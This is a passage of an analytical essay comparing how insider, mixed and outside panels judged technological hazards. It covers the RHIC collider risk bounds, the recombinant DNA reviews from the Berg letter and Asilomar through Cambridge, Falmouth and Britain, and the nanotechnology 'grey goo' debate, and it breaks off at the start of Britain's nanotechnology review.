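# How insider scientific panels judged their own field's hazards, compared with outside reviews

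## What is being compared, and what could explain a difference

Scientists have often had to judge the dangers of their own research. Since the 1970s, governments, laboratories and learned societies have asked biologists about the hazards of recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) and its successor, synthetic biology. They have also asked materials scientists about nanotechnology, climate scientists about geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate, usually to cool it), and computer scientists about artificial intelligence. The people who work in a field know most about it, but it is worrying that their careers, grants and sometimes shares depend on the answer.

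Other reviews of the same technologies have included lawyers, ethicists, social scientists or members of the public alongside practitioners, and a few have left practitioners out. The provisional answer, to be tested against the record, is that groups made up of insiders reached somewhat more reassuring conclusions, but the question a group was given mattered at least as much as who its members were, and insiders who judged a hazard small often still advised caution.

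### Who counts as an insider

A practitioner panel, or insider panel, is a review group whose members all or nearly all work in the field they judge. A mixed panel combines practitioners with people from other disciplines or the public. An outside review is done by people who neither work on the technology nor answer to those who do.

A review can be inside its field through its convener or funder as well as its members. The 2009 panel on the long-term future of AI was made up of AI researchers and convened by their professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) would count as an insider's paper if judged by funder alone, because Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, thanked CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, for helping to pay for the work. Yet he used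 the paper to attack two safety reviews of particle colliders, one of them by a CERN panel.

Outside reviewers can also lose their distance from insiders. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie belonged to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament when he interviewed people in the nuclear weapons complex. As Schyfter and MacKenzie record in *STS and its Challenging Obligations* (2018), he found it morally impossible to condemn them in print after accepting their hospitality. An outside reviewer who depends on insiders for access may well face the same difficulty, so being "outside" is a matter of degree.

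A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or ideological stake that could sway a reviewer's judgment. Outsiders can have one too, for instance if they have spent years campaigning against a technology.

AI companies have recently begun to assess hazards in documents that don't require a panel, such as risk reports and safety cases. In a risk report, a company states how likely its own models are to cause severe harm, and why. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A company that writes either document alone acts as the reviewer, convener and funder.

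### What counts as reassuring

A reassuring conclusion is a finding that the hazard is small or already handled, so no new restraints are needed. This definition combines the panel's judgment of the hazard, its confidence in that judgment and the action it advises, which do not always go together in practice. For example, the scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA advised strict precautions against dangers they could not show to be real.

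An older case shows what the summary "no danger found" can leave out. In the 1940s three physicists, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, worked out whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. According to Kent, they concluded that it was unreasonable to expect such a chain reaction, but they noted a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way than their analysis allowed, and they called further work highly desirable. They gave no odds. Yet Arthur Compton, a senior figure in the bomb project, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that the chance had been calculated at slightly below three in a million, the limit he had set for going ahead. Decades later, Hans Bethe, who had been central to the theoretical work, thought that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large.

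Another reason to give confidence its own entry is that people overstate it. A panel can be right about a hazard and still have no grounds for being so sure. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes the economist Charles Manski's complaint about "incredible certitude" in policy analysis, where exact predictions are routine and admissions of uncertainty are rare. Manski's list of the practices behind it includes "wishful extrapolation" and choosing assumptions to produce a predetermined conclusion.

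To keep the possible explanations for a difference separate, each panel record contains seven facts: the members, the convener, the remit, the verdict on the hazard, the stated confidence, the action advised and what came later. The remit is the question the convener put to the panel, along with anything the panel left out, whether under instruction or by choice.

### A stake in the answer

The most common expectation is that people with a stake in research will find it safe. Kent's example is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to start in 1999. Newspapers had reported speculation that its collisions between gold nuclei might destroy the Earth. For that to happen, lumps of "strange" matter, which contains a type of quark absent from ordinary nuclei, would have to be stable. Some of these lumps, called strangelets,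 would have to carry negative charge, and RHIC would have to be able to make them. One would then have to survive as it slowed down in the surrounding matter, and fuse with nucleus after nucleus until it had consumed the planet. Kent does not challenge the good theoretical reasons for rejecting the first three conditions.

The dispute is over a second argument for safety, which is that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years and the Moon is still there. Busza and colleagues, the physicists Brookhaven consulted, used this to derive upper bounds on the chance of catastrophe over RHIC's ten-year life. On their most cautious assumptions the bound was about one in 10,000, which they said left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues, the CERN panel, used the observed rate of supernovae to derive a bound of two in 100 million. They added that it was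 safe to run RHIC for 500 million years.

Kent objects that a risk bound of two in 100 million, multiplied by the six billion people then alive, allows an expected 120 deaths. No government would have licensed a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. If the experiment ran for 500 million years, the same bound would allow near-certain destruction. British policy on radioactive waste did not accept a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people. Scaled to the whole human population, that standard would require a bound well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. None of these figures is an estimate of the actual risk, which is exactly zero if current physics is right.

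In a note added in 2015, Kent guesses that good physicists made this mistake because they were reassured by how strongly the Moon's survival counts against a large risk. If RHIC were nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, cosmic rays should have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving them would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero, so its survival rules out a risk that large. But if the risk at RHIC were one in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be only one. The Moon's chance of surviving would then be e⁻¹, or about 37%, so its survival is hardly evidence against a risk that small.

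After this criticism Busza and colleagues withdrew the claim that the bounds alone showed safety. Their revised paper tightened the bounds tenfold and rested the case on theory. By Kent's understanding, the US government's go-ahead had relied partly on the first version, and Brookhaven made no visible effort to obtain it afresh. The panel record looks like this:

| Fact | The Brookhaven review of RHIC |
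|---|---|
| Members | Physicists |
| Convener | The laboratory about to run the experiment |
| Remit | Whether collisions could set off a catastrophe; the revised paper expressly left out what risk would be acceptable |
| Verdict on the hazard | Theory firmly excludes a catastrophe |
| Stated confidence | At first, the Moon's survival is enough by itself; after revision, no judgment on whether the bounds suffice |
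| Action advised | No new restraint |
| What came later | The authors withdrew their claim about the bounds; RHIC began running in 2000 without catastrophe |

Kent gives some weight to the objection that counting expected deaths ignores the benefits of physics. However, the public had heard that the risk was negligible, and a cost-benefit argument could show only that it was worth taking.

The episode is only partial evidence about how reviewers' stake in an experiment affects their judgment. Kent complains both that the people in charge of the colliders chose the reviewers and that the reviewers knew little about risk analysis. A risk analyst on Brookhaven's own payroll might have caught the mistake. Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, who belonged to neither group, also treated the bounds as adequate in a commentary in *Nature*, which looks more like a blind spot in the profession than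 self-interest. Kent's remedy, which covers both complaints, is for society to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposes a risky experiment and for the debate to include experts with no stake in it.

If members' personal stakes explain the difference, panels of practitioners should reach reassuring conclusions more often than mixed panels with the same remit. They should do so most often when their members' own projects depend on the outcome.

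### Closeness and doubt

Sociologists of technology have a reason to expect nearly the opposite. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) describes how uncertainty about a technology varies with people's distance from the making of the knowledge about it. Uncertainty is high among the people who ran the tests, because they know how many judgment calls went into the result. It drops, forming the "certainty trough", among those who use the result without having produced it, because they don't see those judgment calls. It rises again farther out, among competitors and among people who, as Brown and Michael explain in *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003), object on moral, economic or political grounds. MacKenzie considers the common assumption that the people closest to a technology trust it most, while the ignorant fear it, an oversimplification.

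Interviews support the left-hand side of the curve fairly well. *Wrong, but Useful* (Christley, Mort and colleagues, 2013) drew on 24 interviews with scientists, officials and others about models of livestock disease, chiefly the ones that guided the culling in Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic. One user of the models admitted spending little time on how uncertain their parameters were, and trusted that "some sort of scientists" had checked. The modellers were much more aware of the weaknesses, but one worried that officials might ignore important advice if modellers were too open about their doubts.

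A panel's published conclusions may therefore not show insiders' doubts. Brown and Michael found the same pattern among researchers working on transplanting animal organs into people, who were unsure of the technique when speaking as scientists but confident about it as entrepreneurs seeking investment. The same person can be at either point on the curve, depending on the audience.

There is also evidence against the curve itself. Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers, and found that they were sometimes less able than users to identify their models' shortcomings, and that makers and users were hard to tell apart. The Los Alamos story does not fit the curve well either, since Bethe, who was close to the calculation, was surer of it than Compton. Any general humility that comes with expertise also seems slight. *Experts’ and Novices’ Perception of Ignorance and Knowledge in Different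 Research Disciplines* reports a survey in which experts believed a little less than novices in the certainty of knowledge, but expertise and academic discipline each accounted for only about 3% of the variation.

Even if the curve is right, it predicts only how confident people will sound, not whether a panel will judge a technology dangerous. It predicts that practitioners will hedge and that the managers and sponsors who repeat their findings will drop the hedges. But doubt about a technology can lead to either verdict. A biologist who is unsure that laboratory containment will hold has a reason for caution, while an AI researcher who sees systems fail at simple tasks every day may therefore dismiss scenarios in which they become too powerful.

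### The power of the remit

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and government, focuses on the panel's task rather than its members. In *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, she argues that the process of giving advice creates the boundary between science and policy. She found that in disputes over regulating carcinogens, the parties defined "science" and "policy" so that the right of interpretation went to whoever suited their interests. They disputed even the term "peer review".

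A panel's convener who asks whether an experiment could destroy the planet has already decided that physicists will answer, but asking whether the experiment should go ahead, and who would bear the risk, calls for other evidence and probably other people. In *Technologies of Humility*, Jasanoff therefore wants assessments to examine framing (how the question was set up), vulnerability, distribution and learning.

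The Brookhaven review is a small illustration. Its revised version assessed the same hazard and reached the same verdict, but the physicists removed their comforting remarks about the bounds and now declined to decide what level of risk was acceptable. By Kent's account, nobody else took up that question. Criticism prompted both changes, so this is not a clean test.

The 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic is another example. Several teams of modellers agreed that wider culling could control the epidemic, and their agreement reassured officials. But Christley and colleagues point out that the teams had all compared a narrow range of policies. The teams' agreement therefore could not show that culling was the only tenable policy, and neither could agreement from more teams with the same brief.

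If this explanation is right, panels with the same remit should reach similar conclusions whoever sits on them, and the same people should give different assessments when their remit changes.

### Why a head count cannot settle it

Counting how many panels of each kind were reassuring cannot isolate the effect of membership, because nobody assigned panels to hazards at random. A laboratory director facing a week of alarming headlines calls in physicists, whereas a ministry facing a long public dispute is more likely to appoint a mixed panel. If mixed panels tend to get the more contested hazards, they will look more cautious even if membership has no effect. Conveners with a stake in the outcome may also give insider panels narrower remits, and a count could not then separate the effect of membership from the effect of the remit.

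The panels also answered different questions. "Is this likely?" and "Is this tolerable?" can get opposite answers from the same facts.

The most serious problem is that the true risk often remains unknown, so a reassuring panel may have been right. The Earth has survived RHIC, but it would almost certainly have survived a one-in-10,000 risk too, so its survival is little evidence that the safety review was sound. When a panel advised precautions and no accident followed, either the precautions worked or there was nothing to prevent.

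Even without these problems, there would be too few panels for the count to settle the question. Suppose 8 of 10 practitioner panels were reassuring, compared with 4 of 10 mixed panels. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this wide if membership made no difference. There are 125,970 ways to choose which 12 of the 20 panels were reassuring. In 9,450 of these, exactly eight of the 12 are practitioner panels; in 1,200, nine are; and in 45, all ten are. That makes 10,695 ways, or 8.5% of the total. Gaps as wide in the other direction add another 8.5%, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.17, or roughly one in six.

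Even a split of nine against four would narrowly miss the conventional significance threshold of 0.05. Twenty panels of each kind, in the original proportions, would give a p-value of about 0.02, but the test assumes that panels are independent, and real panels share members and read one another's reports. A p-value of 0.17 would not show that membership is irrelevant either, since a sample this small can easily miss a real effect. Closer comparisons are more informative than the tally. These could be between two panels with different members that judged the same technology within a few years of each other on a similar remit, or between the judgments of one group of people before and after its remit changed.

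## Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1979

To make recombinant DNA, a biologist cuts a piece of DNA out of one organism and splices it into a carrier, or vector, such as a virus or a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another). The vector takes the foreign DNA into a host cell, which copies it whenever the cell divides. In the 1970s the usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Biologists feared that they might accidentally give it genes for a toxin, antibiotic resistance or cancer, and that the altered bacteria would escape and spread. Between 1974 and 1979 five groups with quite different members judged that danger, so their verdicts can be compared closely.

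### Practitioners raise the alarm

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, told a summer course that for her thesis she planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, raised the first objection in a telephone call to Berg. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Mertz gave up the project, although Berg at first saw no real danger in it. Berg then consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment.

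The worry became general in June 1973, when Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, told a conference on nucleic acids about an enzyme that made it easy to join DNA from different sources. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge. He chose six other scientists for a one-day meeting in April 1974. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, sets out the four recommendations they published that July:

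- Scientists everywhere should hold off from building plasmids that would carry antibiotic resistance or toxins into bacteria that lacked them, and from joining the DNA of animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses.
- They should "carefully weigh" any plan to put other animal DNA into bacterial vectors.
- The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, should set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines.
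- An international meeting should discuss the hazards early in 1975.

Eleven people signed the published version, known as the Berg letter. They included Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford, whose joint work had prompted much of the concern.

The signatories were asking for a halt to their own line of work, and researchers everywhere observed it, according to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995). This fits poorly with the theory that people with a stake in research will find it safe. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) quotes Berg's recollection that the committee's members privately thought the experiments probably carried little or no risk, but that none of them could have called the risk zero.

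The need for colleagues' support affected the scope of the halt. David Baltimore, another member, later said the letter was weaker on ordinary animal DNA than on viruses because the arguments about animal DNA were vaguer and the committee expected more trouble getting a strong recommendation accepted.

### Asilomar, February 1975

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California from February 24 to 27, 1975. Some 90 were American, and the rest came from 12 other countries. Berg had the final say on whom to invite. Four lawyers also took part, and 16 journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended. Nearly everyone with a say in the decisions worked in the field or close to it, so Asilomar was a panel of practitioners, though an unusually large and quarrelsome one.

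Some of the practitioners also had money at stake. Yi notes that Stanford had applied in November 1974 for a patent on the basic technique, and that Berg knew about it. In 1976, Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first big company in the field.

The organizers excluded biological weapons and the genetic modification of people from the conference. Berg and Singer, who were both organizers, write that this was deliberate, because time was short and these uses seemed speculative and far off. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, complained in a passage Grace quotes that the scientists had concentrated on the experiments they wanted to do and ignored commercial uses and possible misuse. Despite the exclusion, one of the conference's working groups called for an international ban on military uses.

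In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the organizers, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, reported that most of the research could resume if the containment matched the estimated risk of each experiment. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory with equipment such as safety cabinets and air locks. Biological containment uses hosts and vectors that cannot survive outside the laboratory.

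| Level | Main precautions | Typical experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from microbes that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | Also restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, and cabinets for work that throws up droplets | Most DNA from cold-blooded animals and simpler organisms, with the safest available host and vector |
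| Moderate | Also gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, and weakened hosts and vectors | DNA from animal viruses, mammals and birds |
| High | Also air locks, showers, treated air and waste, and rigorously tested hosts and vectors | The more dangerous work with disease-causing bacteria |
| Deferred | None thought sufficient | DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, toxin genes, and cultures above 10 liters that could make harmful products |

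The organizers called their assignments to these categories provisional and said that "ignorance" had compelled them to advise caution. Hardly anyone knew how well laboratory bacteria survived outside the laboratory, and molecular biologists did not usually do the experiments needed to find out. The conclusion was cautious in placing new restraints on much of the field, but it also ended the moratorium, so anyone who wanted the halt to continue could reasonably have called it permissive.

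There was also more disagreement than the published statement suggests. In the final show of hands, four or five people voted against, including James Watson and Cohen. Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the Berg letter but now wanted fewer restrictions. Cohen objected that he had not seen the wording. The organizers revised the text after the vote, and Grace quotes the biologist Robert Sinsheimer's complaint that the final version differed from the draft in several significant ways. The organizers also declined to publish the full report of the working group on plasmids, fearing that readers would take it for a minority report.

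Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, changed one recommendation by dissenting alone. The working group on animal viruses proposed to go ahead largely under existing rules, but Lewis refused to sign its report and wanted to wait for safer vectors. A day later the group unanimously endorsed biological as well as physical containment. Lewis worked with potentially dangerous hybrid viruses himself and had been reluctant to share them with laboratories that would not agree to precautions.

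He seems to have been unusual. In 2008, Berg recalled that scientists had often been ready to admit that other people's experiments were risky, but not that their own were. Grace found similar comments from Watson and Maxine Singer, another organizer. Pollack thought he had been able to worry about Mertz's experiment because his own career did not depend on the technique. If it had, he said, he would probably have found a rationalization.

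These remarks are better evidence than the conference's verdict that a personal stake distorts judgment. They also count against MacKenzie's certainty trough, which predicts that people will doubt the work they know best. A more innocent explanation, as Grace points out, is that researchers knew more about their own experiments and all the experiments were in fact safe. But she doubts that such a gap in information would have survived much discussion among experts.

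If the bias was real, the meeting may have helped to limit it by being large enough to include several specialties. Virologists, plasmid specialists and animal cell researchers each suspected that outsiders would restrict their work, but they could also see hazards in one another's work. A panel of seven plasmid specialists would have had no one from another specialty to check its judgment.

The lawyers had influence out of proportion to their number. On the last evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor, described the legal liability that scientists would face if one of their organisms hurt somebody. In Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), a nonscientist recalls the outsiders' job as making the scientists aware of how severe society's sanctions would be. By Fredrickson's account, the session made the scientists more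 determined to agree on something the next morning. The lawyers made caution more attractive but offered no view on how likely an accident was.

In an open letter to the 1975 Asilomar conference, molecular biologists and bacterial geneticists from the activist group Science for the People argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the technology wisely by themselves. They asked for the moratorium to continue until the public had a part in the decision. The conference never formally discussed the letter. The day after the meeting, a new NIH committee adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories, and the NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976.

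### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

That summer, Harvard's plan for a new laboratory gave people outside the field a chance to judge the same hazard. Harvard wanted to do experiments at P3, the second-strictest of the four levels of physical containment in the NIH guidelines. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the City Council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held two crowded hearings and then voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 work. The council also created an advisory board.

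The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board included a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business, a former city councillor, a structural engineer, a public health nurse and an infectious disease physician. None of them worked on recombinant DNA or answered to anyone who did, so the board was an outside review. Krimsky was also a member, so he had served on an outside review before he criticized Asilomar.

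The board spent about four months on the question and heard from scientists who supported the research and scientists who opposed it. It also staged a mock trial, in which the two sides argued and questioned each other in front of the members. This let lay people test technical claims they could not have checked themselves, because each side had reason to point out what the other had left out.

The board accepted P3 research under the NIH guidelines, with further conditions, the Harvard Crimson reported. According to the National Library of Medicine, the city's rules gave laboratory technicians a place on the committees that oversaw the research and required safety training for researchers. The council made the board's recommendations law in February 1977 (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*). By that December, a permanent citizens' committee was hearing suggestions from three of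 the board's members on how to monitor the work (Dahl, 1977, *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*).

A group of outsiders reached much the same conclusion as the practitioners at Asilomar. The board's remit explains this agreement better than its membership does. The city had told the board to review the NIH guidelines and asked whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge, but not whether anyone should be splicing genes at all or who would own the results.

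The comparison has a serious weakness, however, because the board began with guidelines that had grown out of Asilomar and questioned scientists who had followed that debate. It was therefore reviewing an existing plan more than assessing the hazards from scratch. A lay board that had met in 1974, before anyone had written any rules, might have been much harder to satisfy.

Membership seems to have affected the safeguards. The scientists at Asilomar had also recommended training and health checks for laboratory staff, but they left the principal investigator responsible for the experiment and its safety. Cambridge gave a formal role in oversight to technicians, who would probably be the first to catch any infection. The process also earned some trust. The Crimson reported that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board's work.

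### The Falmouth workshop

In June 1977 the NIH sponsored a meeting of about 50 scientists in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider *E. coli* K-12, the strain that nearly everyone used and that laboratories had been growing since the 1920s. The participants included many specialists in gut infections and epidemics, whose knowledge had been scarce at Asilomar. There, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson had asked which members of the plasmid group had experience with organisms that could cause epidemics, and they had sheepishly admitted that they had too little.

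The participants at Falmouth mainly considered whether inserted DNA could turn K-12 into a germ capable of causing an epidemic, and they agreed that it could not. K-12 survives poorly in the human gut, and a bacterium needs many traits working together to colonize people, make them ill and spread to others. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had wanted stricter limits in 1974, had already told the NIH that his own experiments had changed his mind. The NIH, then directed by Fredrickson, drew on the Falmouth conclusion in its case for looser rules. The first substantial relaxation came at the end of 1978.

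Susan Wright, a historian of science, disputes this use of the workshop in *Molecular Politics* (1994). She argues that the focus on epidemics left out other ways people could be harmed. For example, K-12 might pass its plasmids to hardier bacteria in the gut, or make a hormone or toxin inside a laboratory worker without spreading to anyone else. Some participants had warned the NIH that plasmid transfer remained an open question. In her account, officials and scientists then presented a narrow finding as if it had settled the safety of the whole technique.

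Scientists who favored relaxing the rules could answer part of this. Bernard Davis, a Harvard microbiologist, argued that any altered bacteria should be at a disadvantage against wild ones, because they had not evolved to carry the extra genes. If he was right, the hardier bacteria would lose the foreign DNA too. Some direct evidence followed in 1979, when Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at the NIH reported that mice fed K-12 carrying DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in mice, did not become infected. Critics objected to drawing general conclusions from one virus and one host.

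Wright's criticism seems fair as an account of how the NIH used the workshop, even though the participants were probably right about K-12. It is much easier to judge whether this strain can start an epidemic than to decide what precautions the research needs, and answering the first question cannot settle the second. The infection specialists at Falmouth are also hard to classify as insiders, because their work was further from gene splicing than that of the scientists at Asilomar but closer to the hazard. They were more reassuring because they knew how hard it is for a bacterium to cause an epidemic.

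### Britain's mixed panel

Britain's main advisory body, the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, included trade-union nominees, representatives of management and people appointed to speak for the public interest, as well as scientists. A government working party had reported in January 1975, a month before Asilomar, and ministers set up the group at the end of 1976. It advised on proposed experiments case by case, and from 1978 the law required laboratories to notify it of their plans.

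This panel had a stronger claim than any American panel to include the people who would bear the risk, but it relaxed its requirements at about the same time as the NIH. In 1979 it adopted a scheme devised by Sydney Brenner, one of the organizers of Asilomar. Assessors estimated the chance that an organism would get into a person, the chance that the inserted gene would then make an active product, and the damage the product could do, and multiplied the three. Under this scheme, most experiments required less containment than before.

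One advantage of the scheme was that anyone who disagreed with a rating could say which of the three numbers was wrong, whereas the categories at Asilomar had rested largely on intuition. The British experience is some evidence that mixed membership does not by itself keep a panel cautious once its experts have become less worried. It does not show whether the lay members were persuaded or simply deferred to a method a scientist had designed.

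### What happened to the feared accidents

The feared hazards do not seem to have occurred. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, writes that scientists have done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented hazard to public health. Biologists also learned that genes move between species in nature, which made the technique seem less strange. Berg and Singer reported in 1995 that most of the experiments were unregulated and that good high schools taught them.

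Berg has conceded that he and his colleagues overestimated the risks, but maintains that caution was sensible when they had no data. This seems right, since a precaution can be reasonable even if the danger turns out not to exist, especially if the people who impose it are willing to remove it later.

The good outcome does not show that the safeguards would have contained dangerous organisms. The geneticist George Church told Grace that he and his colleagues had retested the principle behind the crippled *E. coli* strains. These strains lacked a gene for making a nutrient they needed, so they were supposed to die outside the laboratory. They survived when they could feed on the remains of ordinary *E. coli*, which are plentiful in guts and sewers. Researchers in San Francisco also broke the rules during the race to clone the insulin gene, Yi notes.

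The organizers of the Asilomar conference set biological weapons aside as a remote concern, but Soviet weapons scientists were soon using recombinant DNA techniques to engineer pathogens, as became known after the Soviet Union collapsed. Reviewers who consider only accidents may judge them correctly and still miss the larger danger. Baltimore still thinks that natural organisms make more promising weapons than artificial ones, and nothing suggests that a discussion at Asilomar would have stopped a secret military program.

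### Who was missing

In February 2025, a meeting called "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology" brought about 300 people to the same conference center for the 50th anniversary. The organizers invited ethicists, social scientists and others from outside biology, and made biological weapons one of the main themes. Both choices addressed long-standing complaints about the 1975 meeting.

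Historians repeated some of those complaints in work published around the anniversary. Yi asks why the debates had so little room for people like Mertz, who had thought about the social consequences of genetic engineering before most of her seniors and had given up an experiment because of its risks. She is not on the 1975 list of participants. In an essay for *Science*, excerpted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking responsibility*, Benjamin Hurlbut argues that letting scientists govern themselves may have protected their autonomy for a while but eventually bred "reactive distrust".

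Participants had noticed gaps in expertise much earlier. Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist who voted against the final statement, regretted the absence of ecologists with a broad view. Krimsky listed experts in public health, the environment and safety at work as missing too. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) describes a 25th-anniversary meeting in 2000 as concluding that the original model no longer suited new technologies, partly because commercial interests had undermined the case for scientists regulating themselves. Organizers have nevertheless borrowed the name and format for meetings on other technologies, including geoengineering and AI.

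Judging by the later panels, not all the people missing from Asilomar would have made it more cautious. More specialists in infectious disease would probably have made the conference less worried about epidemics, as they did at Falmouth. Technicians might have accepted the verdict and asked for a say in how laboratories carried it out. Experts on weapons or the biotechnology business could not have contributed much without a different remit.

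### The panel records

| Fact | Berg committee, 1974 | Asilomar, 1975 | Cambridge board, 1976–77 | Falmouth, 1977 | British advisory group, from 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Seven practitioners at the meeting; eleven signed the letter | About 150 scientists, nearly all practitioners, and four lawyers | Local residents, none working on recombinant DNA | About 50 scientists, many of them specialists in infection | Scientists, union nominees, management and public-interest members |
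| Convener | National Academy of Sciences, through Berg | Berg's organizing committee, for the Academy | Cambridge City Council | Scientists sponsored by the NIH | British government |
| Remit | How to deal with possible hazards of the new technique | Whether and how to resume; weapons and human genetic modification left out | Whether P3 work could harm public health in the city | Whether *E. coli* K-12 could become an epidemic germ | What containment each proposed experiment needed |
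| Verdict on the hazard | Possible and hard to predict | Possible; serious for a few experiments | Acceptable with added safeguards | No realistic prospect of an epidemic strain | Varied by experiment; lower for most after 1979 |
| Stated confidence | Low | Low; "ignorance" was the reason for caution | Conditional on the safeguards | High on the question of epidemics | Estimates for each experiment, with no single verdict |
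| Action advised | Voluntary moratorium on some experiments | Resume most work under graded containment; defer some | Proceed under NIH guidelines and extra local rules | None as a group; the NIH used the finding to support looser rules | Containment matched to each case |
| What came later | Researchers observed the moratorium | The NIH adopted the rules, then relaxed them from late 1978; no documented harm to public health | The council made the proposals law | Wright criticized the narrow question; the feared epidemic never came | It relaxed its requirements in 1979; a successor took over in 1984 |

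## Nanotechnology, 2000 to 2012

The scientists at Asilomar were judging one technique, whereas nanotechnology covers almost any work on materials and devices with features between about 1 and 100 nanometers across (a nanometer is a millionth of a millimeter). Sunscreen makers, chip designers and drug developers all do such work. In its 2001 budget year, the US government started the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a coordinated program to promote the field. By 2003 people were arguing about two hazards that were both associated with nanotechnology but had little else in common.

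Some feared that manufactured nanoparticles or nanotubes (hollow carbon fibers thousands of times thinner than a hair) would harm workers, consumers or wildlife. Others feared "grey goo", a swarm of microscopic machines that would copy themselves without limit and consume everything in their way. According to Physics World's *Nano threats and challenges* (2003), scientists considered the first fear reasonable and the second ridiculous, and most feared a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops.

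### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined an "assembler", a machine that would build things molecule by molecule, including copies of itself. If each copy took 1,000 seconds, one machine could become about 69 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. Drexler calculated that the machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, provided their raw materials lasted. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, popularized the idea in *Wired* in 2000, and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* followed in 2002. In April 2003 a British tabloid reported that Prince Charles was also worried.

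Repeated doubling is easy to accept, since some bacteria can double in about 20 minutes, though they have not covered the planet because they run out of food. People disputed whether anyone could build a self-replicating assembler at all, and whether it could find energy and materials outside a laboratory.

Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that nobody could build a molecular assembler. He said an assembler would need "fingers" to control every atom around the site of a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too big to fit in the space and would stick to the atoms they moved. Eric Drexler, who had proposed assemblers, replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes (the cell's protein-building machinery) already assemble molecules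 without them. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can make only a limited range of materials.

In 2000, Robert Freitas, who was sympathetic to Drexler, found a different limit, based on the heat replicators would give off as they worked. Replicators that consumed the biosphere slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need about 20 months, and faster ones would run hotter and be easier to detect. This limits how quickly the disaster could happen unnoticed, but doesn't show that it is impossible.

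Two British groups were dismissive of the idea of self-replicating nanorobots. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reports that many participants at a workshop of scientists and engineers that year thought such machines were probably physically impossible. The next year, a mixed working group wrote in an annex to its report that it had found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that they were possible, and no interest in building them among mainstream scientists or companies. This is a weaker claim than impossibility, and probably the right one to make. The two verdicts are not independent, because the workshop was part of the working group's study.

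Drexler had by then moved some way toward his critics. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing would not need free-living replicators, so an accident was unlikely, although someone might still build them on purpose. A US review was more agnostic about the technology. Congress had asked whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, and *A Matter of Size* (2006), a report by a National Research Council committee, concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well such systems might eventually perform. Nobody has yet built the kind of machine Drexler described. The British and American reviews probably differ in tone mostly because the British group was looking for a hazard that regulators should deal with immediately, while the American committee was considering a technology that might exist one day.

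### Britain's workshop and working group

In June 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Corporate Watch (2004), a campaign group critical of big business, suspected that the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, wanted eminent scientists to declare the technology safe and so "park" the controversy.

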